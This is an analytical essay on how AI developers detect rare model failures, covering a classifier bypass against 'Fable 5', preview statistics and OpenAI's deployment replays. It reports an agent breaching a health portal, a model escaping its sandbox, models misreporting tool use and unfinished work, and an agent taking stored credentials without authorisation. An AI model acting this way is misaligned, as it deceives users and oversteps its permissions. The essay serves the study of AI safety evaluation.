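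Some evidence also supports Anthropic's position. Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, and the classifiers seem much better at catching the other parts. They flagged 407 of 410 attempts at a benchmark that involves building working exploits, although they took 27 turns on average to do so and nobody in that test was trying to evade them.

On the public evidence, Amazon was right to report the bypass, and Anthropic had good reason to fix it quickly. The case for shutting down the model worldwide is much weaker, unless the government knew something it hasn't published. But almost all of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic or a reviewer it selected, and Amazon's own report would do more to settle these questions than any of that evidence.

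Anthropic had also made its own reassurances harder to believe by saying publicly for two months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release.

### The model's return

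On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extremely strong.

Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was too pessimistic, at least for the technique in the report. The second looks right, since Anthropic concedes that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

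It's hard to tell how much the government's involvement contributed to the fix. Anthropic said it had moved quickly even though it considered the bypass a borderline case. Axios' source believed the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when it first heard about it. Without the controls, Anthropic might have trained the same classifier in July, or it might have decided the extra interruptions weren't worth it.

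Few customers who report a problem have that much leverage. If a small company had found the same bypass and Anthropic had judged it minor, the matter would probably have ended there, because small companies don't have direct access to the Treasury secretary. Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks, and is drafting a shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

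### Why customers speak up or keep quiet

A customer who reports a serious fault may lose the product. After Amazon's report, Anthropic had to cut off Mythos 5 for all Glasswing partners, including those that were using it to secure their own software. Some waited two weeks to get it back and others waited longer, though none of them had done anything wrong. The next partner to find a jailbreak may therefore prefer to tell Anthropic privately or to tell no one. One engineer told Fortune that employees at Amazon joked that their company had "snitched", while others were sorry that they had never got to try Fable 5.

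A developer can also easily withdraw one customer's access to a preview. Weeks before the shutdown, the government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. The reason was suspected foreign ties, not complaints. But a partner that depends on the model can see how easily it could lose access, and may not want a reputation for being difficult.

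Confidentiality terms mostly affect whom a customer can tell. The agreements between AI developers and their preview partners are private, but software companies have for decades restricted what customers can say about their products. Oracle's database licence, for example, barred customers from publishing benchmark results without the company's consent. Such terms are known as DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests had made Oracle's database look slow.

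Under a term like this, a customer can complain to the vendor but can't discuss problems with other customers. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder once at each of ten banks. Each bank's staff may conclude that they set something up badly, and nine of the banks may never mention it. If the staff could talk to each other, they would quickly realise that the agent was at fault.

Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it helps attackers. The Fable 5 disclosure happened to avoid this problem, because Moussouris made the three words public while the model was offline, and the new classifier was in place by the time the model returned.

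Endorsement deals also make customers less candid. Anthropic's launch post includes a section of early feedback, described as a selection of what customers with early access were seeing. The reports of Stripe and IMC elsewhere in the post are entirely favourable, as is usual in advertising. A company that has just praised a product in public will find it awkward to announce a month later that the product deleted its records. It can still tell the vendor privately, but the person who arranged the endorsement may be reluctant to pass the message on.

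A competitor is a useful source of reports because it has good reason to look for faults and publicize them, though it also has reason to exaggerate them. If the failure can be reproduced, the reporter's motives hardly matter, and a vendor would be wrong to dismiss the report because of them. Anthropic could check for itself that "fix this code" worked. The parties kept arguing about how much it mattered, and on that question both the rival's opinion and the developer's deserve some suspicion.

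Fear of liability can also discourage customers from reporting problems. If an agent at an accounting firm sends one client's tax return to another, the firm could report the error to the developer, but its lawyer may warn that the client could use a written report against the firm. The cheapest option for the firm is to apologise to the client, switch off the agent and put nothing in writing, which leaves the developer unaware of the problem.

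Developers can learn of some failures without a report by keeping records of what customers do. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be retained for 30 days, partly so that it can study new jailbreaks. But if customers stop using a model because of such a policy, they also stop reporting its faults. Microsoft restricted its use of Fable 5 over the retention policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*.

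### Complaints that pull in one direction

The reporting rate is the share of failures that users notice, recognise and report. If they notice half of a model's failures, recognise half of those and report a fifth of the ones they recognise, the developer hears of 5%. Doctors also under-report the side effects of drugs, and regulators have had to work with incomplete reports.

A low reporting rate is harder to correct for because it varies with the kind of failure. Suppose that in one month a model wrongly blocks 100 honest requests and wrongly answers 100 dangerous ones, and that users report 30% of the wrongful blocks and 1% of the dangerous answers. The developer receives 30 complaints that the model is too strict and one that it is too lax. A developer that simply followed this feedback would loosen the safeguards. These numbers are invented, but the users who complained about Fable 5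 in its first days did say that its safeguards were too broad, while the report that they were too weak came from people who had set out to break them.

Users can make a developer change course quickly when they know about a problem. Anthropic originally planned to make Fable 5 less helpful to people building competing frontier models without telling them. It disclosed this in the system card, and Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a massive negative reaction, after which Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. Such requests now go visibly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. But users were reacting to the disclosure. Without it, they would have received slightly worse answers and probably blamed their own prompts.

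A customer's report can name the wrong model even though the switch between models is visible. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes professional testers who couldn't readily tell whether they were getting a Mythos-class model or a lesser one, so some customers will surely report Opus 4.8's mistakes as Fable 5's.

### When the injured party is not a customer

The incentives above all depend on a user of the product suffering the failure, or at least seeing it, but an agent with internet access can harm people who don't use the product.

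In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the US Treasury secretary within two days of the model's release, although nobody had shown that it had harmed anyone. News of an actual breach took about three months to reach the government that owned the portal. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the difference is unsurprising, because Amazon had experts testing the model, a direct line to its developer and a chief executive whose calls officials answered. The people responsible for the portal had no role in testing OpenAI's agent and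 no account representative to contact.

Even a victim who notices an AI agent's intrusion may not recognise it as a failure of an AI model, because it can look like any other unwanted traffic. The natural response is to block it and look for a criminal. The victim has only the traces the agent left, without the record the developer may have of what it did and why.

A tester is in a much better position than a customer to notice and report a problem. An external partner testing a later model, Mythos 5.1, saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model, and read files outside the sandbox. The partner knew which model was running, where its limits were and whom to tell. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and published it.

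When an AI agent harms outsiders, the report has to go from the developer to the victim. The developer has to find the incident in its own records, work out whose system its agent entered and tell the owner, who may respond with a lawsuit or a new law. The developer has at least as much reason to keep quiet as any customer. Another complaints channel would not solve this, because patients whose records are in a portal the agent entered could not complain until they knew that an AI agent had been there and which company's it was.

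## How much a trouble-free preview proves about rare failures

A preview sometimes ends with no reports of a failure that worried the developer, such as an agent deleting files its user wanted to keep. This is good news, but the failure may have been too rare to appear, or it may have gone unreported. A short calculation gives an upper limit on how common the failure could be. This limit is higher than most people would guess, and it rises further when the calculation accounts for how previews work in practice.

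### The rule of three

Call the failure's prevalence p. Each session then has a probability p of failing and 1 − p of going well. If sessions are independent of each other, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p at which so quiet a preview would happen only 5% of the time, and treat anything higher as implausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

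p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of 1,500 patients in a drug trial suffers a certain side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 500. Vaccine developers use similar arithmetic to decide how large a trial must be to catch a rare harm. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a trial of this size would find no cases less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that the product is safe.

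A hypothetical preview has 50 customers, about as many as Project Glasswing had at first. Each customer runs 1,000 sessions a day for 14 days, which makes 700,000 sessions in total, all without a failure. The limit is then 3/700,000, or about 4.3 failures per million sessions. If the public later runs 100 million sessions a day, a failure at that rate will happen about 430 times a day.

The true number could be much lower, or zero. The preview just can't distinguish between zero and 430.

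A failure that occurs once in ten million sessions has about a 7% chance of appearing at least once in the preview's 700,000 sessions, or 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^700,000. The other 93% of the time, the developer doesn't see the failure and releases the model, and the public then encounters it about ten times a day. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, the developer would need 30 million sessions, which would take the 50 customers 600 days and the public about seven hours.

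These limits apply better to misaligned behaviour, which occurs at some rate in ordinary work, than to unsafe capabilities, which may not appear until somebody asks for them.

### Failures that nobody reports

The calculation so far assumes that the developer hears of every failure. If only a fraction d of failures is reported, the chance that a session produces a reported failure is p × d, and the limit becomes 3/(nd). With a reporting rate of 10%, the limit for the same preview rises to 43 failures per million sessions, or about 4,300 a day after general release.

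A preview with no reported problems can also support very different conclusions about different types of failure. Using the same invented reporting rates as before, 30% for wrongful blocks and 1% for dangerous answers, a developer that receives no reports of either can infer an upper limit of about 1,400 wrongful blocks a day, but about 43,000 dangerous answers a day.

The developer can't infer the reporting rate, d, from silence, because a perfect model with observant customers and a bad model with customers who miss its failures would both produce no reports. The developer has to estimate d in some other way. Without that estimate, it can't put an upper limit on the failure rate.

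### Customers whose sessions are alike

The 700,000 sessions come from only 50 organisations, and sessions within an organisation resemble each other. A bank's staff use the same files, instructions and old database, so if the agent handles that database on Monday, it will probably handle it on Tuesday. The Tuesday session therefore adds less information than a session at a different company would.

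The standard correction for this in survey statistics is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per customer (14,000 in the example) and ρ is the correlation between sessions of the same customer. ρ is 0 if two sessions at one bank are no more alike than sessions at two different companies, and 1 if a customer's sessions all fail or all succeed. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the number of independent sessions that would be equally informative.

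Even a small correlation matters because m is large. With ρ = 0.01, the design effect is about 141, so 700,000 sessions provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

| Assumption | Highest plausible prevalence | Failures a day at 100 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions, every failure reported | 4.3 per million | 430 |
| Independent sessions, one failure in ten reported | 43 per million | 4,300 |
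| ρ = 0.001, every failure reported | 64 per million | 6,400 |
| ρ = 0.01, every failure reported | 600 per million | 60,000 |

These corrected figures are approximations, because the design effect describes the error of an average and works less well for a count of zero. It also assumes that customers are about equally active, but in a real preview a few may produce most of the traffic. The ρ values of 0.001 and 0.01 are guesses, since a developer can't estimate ρ for a failure it has never seen.

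Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files only on an old storage system that 1% of organisations still run. The chance that none of the 50 partners runs that system is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Adding more companies would lower that chance, but running more sessions at the same 50 would not.

Mistakes can also come one after another, as when an agent repeats the same error all morning. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat this case more carefully than the design effect does. Their model includes both the unknown chance that any run of a program fails and the unknown chance that a run fails if the previous one did.

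### The people missing from the preview

A larger preview can make up for low reporting and for sessions that resemble one another, but not for having the wrong participants.

Suppose one public session in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and one attack in five succeeds. At 100 million sessions a day, that makes 1,000 attacks a day, of which 200 succeed. A preview restricted to vetted companies contains no attackers, so it will show no successful attacks however long it lasts. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls as sessions accumulate, but it applies only to users like the partners.

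A formula with a constant failure rate p also can't describe attackers who adapt. Once somebody finds a jailbreak that works, they can reuse it and post it on a forum, so the failure rate may be close to zero in the first week and high in the second.

The selection of partners can also make a model look worse than it is. The Glasswing partners spent their days searching real software for flaws, which few members of the public do, so a fault in how the model handles exploits would probably come up more often during the preview than after general release. The developer has to ask, for each failure, whether its partners are more or less likely than the public to trigger it.

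### Severity

A developer that ranked faults only by frequency would fix the wrong ones first. A fault that occurs 430 times a day and costs the user $20 each time does about $860,000 of damage in 100 days. A fault that occurs once in ten billion sessions would happen about once in the same period. If that one session helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, it could easily do more damage than all the occurrences of the common fault together, and it may harm patients.

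The hypothetical preview has a 0.007% chance of revealing the hospital fault. To put an upper limit of one in ten billion on the fault's rate by counting sessions without it, the developer would need 30 billion such sessions. The preview group would take more than 1,600 years to produce that many. The public could do so in 300 days, but if the true rate were at the limit, about three hospitals would have been attacked by then.

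A limit of 4.3 per million is useful for a failure that wastes ten minutes of someone's time, so previews are good evidence about such failures. A developer goes wrong by using the same trouble-free fortnight as evidence about the hospital.

### What aircraft software taught engineers

Software engineers had this argument about aircraft more than thirty years ago. The most quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although it formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

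In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli used the formula above in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to work out how long it would take to test such software. They required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means one failure every ten billion hours on average. A tester would wait more than a million years to see a single failure with one copy of the software, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

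Engineers had hoped to get around this by fixing bugs until the software was good enough, then using the trend to predict how good it had become. This is close to what a developer does with feedback from lighthouse customers. Butler and Finelli tried the idea on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, each fix cut the failure rate to roughly a quarter of its previous level. But reaching the target would have taken 23 fixes, and the last of those bugs was so rare that testers would have needed about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

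Testers find the common bugs first. The remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in test data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

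A fix can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the changed program for a long time. This is a serious problem for AI models because developers may change the safeguards in response to early use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Sessions from before such a change are weaker evidence about the product the public gets.

Littlewood and Strigini also answered a slightly different question: if a program has run for a certain time without failing, how long will it keep going? For an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate, the chance of surviving a further time t after a quiet time t₀ is

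t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So there are even odds that the program will run without failing for as long again as it already has. For the invented preview, that means even odds that the first failure will come within the next 700,000 sessions, which the public will run in about ten minutes. The chance of getting through the whole first day without a failure is about 0.7%.

These odds show how little evidence the two trouble-free weeks provide by themselves. They are too pessimistic for most real cases, because a developer always knows something about its model before a preview.

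Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that engineers could now simulate far more testing than before, and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. They thought the doubt was now about whether the simulated conditions are right and whether the automated judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Both doubts apply to language models too. A developer can run a billion sessions overnight if it can pay for them, but no human will read them, and if the judging program misses one failure in ten, running more sessions won't correct that. OpenAI, which replays old conversations to test new models, has measured how rare a failure it can still detect that way.

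### Test miles for self-driving cars

The argument became famous outside software engineering through its application to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to travel to prove they are as safe as human drivers. The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

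That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If some people do, the developer has to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars are 20% safer than people, the developer would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have a good chance of showing it. The closer the cars come to human performance, the longer it takes to tell the two apart. An AI developer faces the same problem if it wants to show that a new model deletes files slightly less often than the old one.

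Kalra and Paddock also had to deal with under-reporting, even though car crashes are loud, expensive and often illegal to conceal. Drivers reported only about half of all crashes, 190 out of an estimated 382 per 100 million miles. For injuries, the figures were 77 out of 103, so people apparently report serious events more reliably.

In a 2025 mailing list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software engineering writer Derek Jones called the estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years "just silly" because it assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years, and Tesla sells more than a million cars a year.

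Jones is right that the number of years depends entirely on the size of the fleet. But the number of miles stays the same, and putting 100,000 cars on public roads is already a release rather than a test before one. Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, defended the conclusion on narrower grounds, saying that anyone whose only evidence is accident-free miles must wait a long time before claiming acceptable safety. He agreed that the method's assumptions, such as that the car and the pattern of driving never change, are normally wrong. But a claim that fails even under these favourable assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

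By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock asked for, and it had done so by carrying passengers. By the company's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse. These reductions are large and injuries are common enough to count, so the distance is ample for that comparison. It is still too short for comparing deaths, because even 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. The cars also travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the miles are weak evidence of how safely they would drive on a snowy country lane.

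Kalra and Paddock still recommended simulations, other kinds of tests, and pilot studies before widespread use, together with rules that change as evidence comes in. A limited preview is a kind of pilot study, so their report supports having one, but it doesn't support treating a trouble-free preview as proof that rare failures won't occur.

### Starting from what the developer already knows

Before a preview begins, the developer already has test results, red-teamers' reports and experience with earlier models. Judging the model by its preview sessions alone would waste this evidence. Bayesian statistics can combine it with the preview results. The developer first states how likely it considers each possible failure rate, which is called a prior, and then updates the prior with what the preview showed.

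A full prior requires a view on how likely each possible failure rate is. Few people have such a view, so most have to invent part of the prior. The invented parts hardly matter when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but they can decide the answer when there are few or none. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that such extra assumptions "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

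Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring only a partial belief from the assessor, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain level. It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least confidence in safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to the RAND problem and extends it to systems that sometimes fail in use, as AI systems will.

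As a simple case, suppose that before the invented preview, tests have made the developer 80% confident that a failure occurs at most once in ten million sessions, and that it has no other opinion about the rate. The worst case consistent with this belief is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in ten million and a 20% chance that it is just above whatever limit the developer wants to establish. After 700,000 sessions without a failure, the developer can be at least 99% confident that the rate is below 4.3 per million, 88% confident that it is below one per million, and 81% confident that it is below one in five million. Its confidence that the rate is at most one in ten million remains 80%.

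A trouble-free preview adds a lot of confidence about failures it had a fair chance of revealing, but almost none about rarer ones. Littlewood and Strigini found the same for software in 1993. After testing a program for a thousand hours, an engineer can believe it will typically run for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed that before the test.

The source of the 80% is therefore very important, and a good record with earlier models provides only limited support for it. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a method and then sees it succeed n times out of n, they should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models, that probability is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. This estimate also assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten,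 but developers usually release a new model because it can do things the old ones couldn't.

The method is more promising as a way to plan the stages of a release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes an approach called "confidence bootstrapping". The developer calculates a conservative lower limit on the chance of operating without failure over a short period ahead, and allows only as much use as that limit justifies. If the period passes without a failure, the limit rises and more people can join. The invented example does the opposite, increasing use 2,000-fold in one step, from 50,000 sessions a day to 100 million, on the evidence of a single fortnight.

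### Extrapolating from the worst cases

The other reply is that a developer can learn more from a trouble-free preview than that it had no failures. A model's answers are partly random, so a request that was refused may have had a 2% chance of getting a dangerous answer. The developer can estimate that chance by sending the same request 500 more times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting rare failures. Each request has an elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability is very low for most requests, and much of the danger often comes from the few where it is highest. If the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, a developer can measure that rise on a small sample and extrapolate to a large one.

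To do this, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They take the ten highest scores in the sample and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study extremes such as record floods, suggests that these points should fall on a nearly straight line if the scores have a common type of tail called a Gumbel tail. The researchers fit a line to the points and extend it. With 1,000 requests, they can observe the worst one in a thousand and use the line to estimate roughly how bad the worst one in 100,000 will be.

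The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote thousands of these requests. From samples of 100 to 1,000, the researchers forecast how likely the most effective request among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to elicit the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Underestimating the probability is the worse error here. The method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores rather than just the highest.

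A factor of ten is still a wide margin. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The absolute errors looked tiny only because the probabilities themselves were so small. Most of the tests also measured the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because that is easy to compute, but a real attacker would accept any wording. In a smaller and more realistic test that sampled whole answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

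The researchers also tested their forecasts on misaligned behaviour. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that turned the model into various kinds of assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again more accurate than the simpler method's, with an average error of 0.05 against 0.12. But the researchers acknowledge that a model that chooses such an answer in a test may not act the same way in real use.

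They found that a large deployment can be likely to produce at least one harmful answer even when no single request is, because many small chances add up. Spot checks can miss this risk, since a tester who tried each request once could see only safe answers.

For the invented preview, the method would have to forecast about as far ahead as anyone has shown it can. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled, and the first week of general release would bring 700 million sessions, exactly 1,000 times the preview. They expect the line to hold beyond that range, but nobody has checked. Rerunning 700,000 sessions a hundred times each would also take a lot of compute, though a developer could stop early on sessions that look harmless. Long agent sessions would be harder to rerun.

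Newer methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, so that harmful answers become common enough to count. The researchers then correct for how much more likely the altered model was to give each answer. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer. The method estimates how likely a given request is to produce a harmful answer, but it doesn't show which requests people will send.

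Like the rule of three, the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues assumes that future requests will come from the same mix as the sample, and it leaves out attackers who adapt. They suggest using past traffic or a small beta test to get a realistic mix, which is sensible for ordinary users. But the choice of mix can change the forecast considerably. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the assumed set of prompts. A developer that takes its prompts from 50 hand-picked companies will therefore get a forecast of how the model behaves for those companies.

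## Measuring failures from usage logs and replayed conversations

If people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can log their requests and the model's answers, and have another model search the log for answers that went wrong. This can reveal failures before customers report them, including failures that users had no chance of noticing.

GPT-5.1, for example, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, a behavior OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The user gets a plausible answer that seems researched, so they see no reason to complain.

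Usage logs alone are a poor way to prevent harm because they record a failure only after it has happened to somebody. OpenAI therefore also uses deployment simulation, replaying past conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release.

### How a replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026) and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

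Suppose somebody is using GPT-5.2 to plan a holiday and asks in their fourth message when a museum opens. After software strips identifying details from recent traffic, OpenAI picks this message at random. It keeps the conversation up to and including the question, discards GPT-5.2's answer and everything after it, and has the new model answer instead. The new model therefore receives a real request in its real context, with few signs that it is a test.

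OpenAI repeats this for a large random sample of conversations. An automated auditor then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI hasn't seen before, and OpenAI adds any that matter to its list of known kinds. A grader (another language model with fixed instructions) checks each answer for every kind on the list. If the grader flags 20 of 200,000 answers for one kind, the forecast for that kind is 10 failures per 100,000.

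After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates. This check is the best part of the method because it can show that a numerical forecast was badly wrong, as one of OpenAI's was, whereas nobody can disprove a preview customer's claim that a model is reliable.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to false claims about using tools. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after that model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

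The replays were good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), while one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, correctly predicted it in 7 (54%).

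That is a small sample, and three of the older test's six misses were on extremist content, where it recorded no failures by any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. Including the smaller changes narrows the lead to 20 correct predictions against 16, out of 27.

The forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). This is good for such rare events. But the researchers also compared the replays with the simplest possible forecast, that each GPT-5.4 rate would be the same as GPT-5.2's, and overall the replays did not beat it. A few of the results, in failures per 100,000 answers, show why:

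| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming that unfinished work was complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, an increase the no-change forecast missed. They also implied that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the problem was almost solved. Instead, calculator hacking tripled, to 21 times the rate forecast from the replays.

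When rates barely change, the replays have little room to improve on the no-change forecast. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer than that forecast in eight. Developers most need to know about these large changes, so the replays are more useful than the overall result suggests.

To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model. Apart from chance, any error in this test had to come from the replay rather than from a change in what people asked. The largest errors came mostly from the replay, and the researchers suspect that it ran the model differently from the live product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a faulty copy more easily than they can predict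 what people will ask next.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The researchers set a higher threshold, about 0.003%, for discovering unknown kinds of misbehaviour, which is harder than counting known ones. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations they audited after release. They assumed that the audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and it found no new kinds.

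The rule of three would give a much lower limit for 700,000 conversations, about 0.0004%, but only if the auditor could recognise a new failure from a single example. The researchers' threshold is more realistic. At 100 million conversations a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur about 2,900 times a day.

There is also little evidence that the audit detects as much as the researchers assumed. They found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that was one fairly common behaviour they already knew about.

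### GPT-5.6 at work inside OpenAI

By July, OpenAI was using replays to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol. For ChatGPT, it predicted that Sol would produce about as much disallowed content as GPT-5.5 and misrepresent unfinished work about 30% less often. The replays contained no calculator hacking and no new kinds of misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI also forecast GPT-5.5's rates before that model's release, but then changed its replay system so much that it could no longer fairly compare the forecasts with the outcomes. It has promised to make such comparisons a priority. Engineers will presumably keep improving the system, so the same problem will recur unless OpenAI keeps the old version running long enough to check its forecasts.

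Replaying the work of a coding agent is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent edits files and sends commands to other computers. An unreleased model that did this on live systems might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another language model simulate the response to each command. This simulator gets a copy of the code as it was during the original session, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to some online services.

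In the June study, which used 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, these aids made the simulation much more realistic. A judging model that saw a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without the aids. For Sol the figure was 42%, still fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour in coding on a scale from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or switching off a monitoring system. In the replays, Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of Sol. It described the absolute rates as low and had seen no severity-4 actions, which must be part of a broader misaligned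 plan.

In one published example, a user asked Sol to keep a data pipeline running, but a job on a remote machine couldn't read its cloud files. Without the user's authorisation, Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied a file of access tokens to the remote machine and restarted the job. Someone who saw only that the job was running again might well have been pleased.

The replays and the monitoring agree, which is good evidence that the increase was real. Agreement was slightly easier to reach than it looks, because the replayed sessions included some from employees' use of an earlier version of Sol as well as sessions from GPT-5.5.

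OpenAI warned that these results indicate risk inside the company and do not directly measure how safe the model is for outsiders. Its employees often run Sol at the highest reasoning settings, and OpenAI suspects that this made it more persistent, which would partly explain the increase. Instructions that emphasise persistence can make the problem worse. Customers who use lower settings may therefore see less of this behaviour than OpenAI did, but those who tell the agent never to give up may see more.

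### Business customers were not in the sample

The 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations included none from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's programming interface (API) or Codex. Williams and colleagues also left out conversations with attached files and those of people who didn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The exclusions respect users' choices, and OpenAI promises API customers that it won't train on their data unless they opt in. But the GPT-5.6 preview partners used the model through the API and Codex, so the main study contained no examples of that kind of use.

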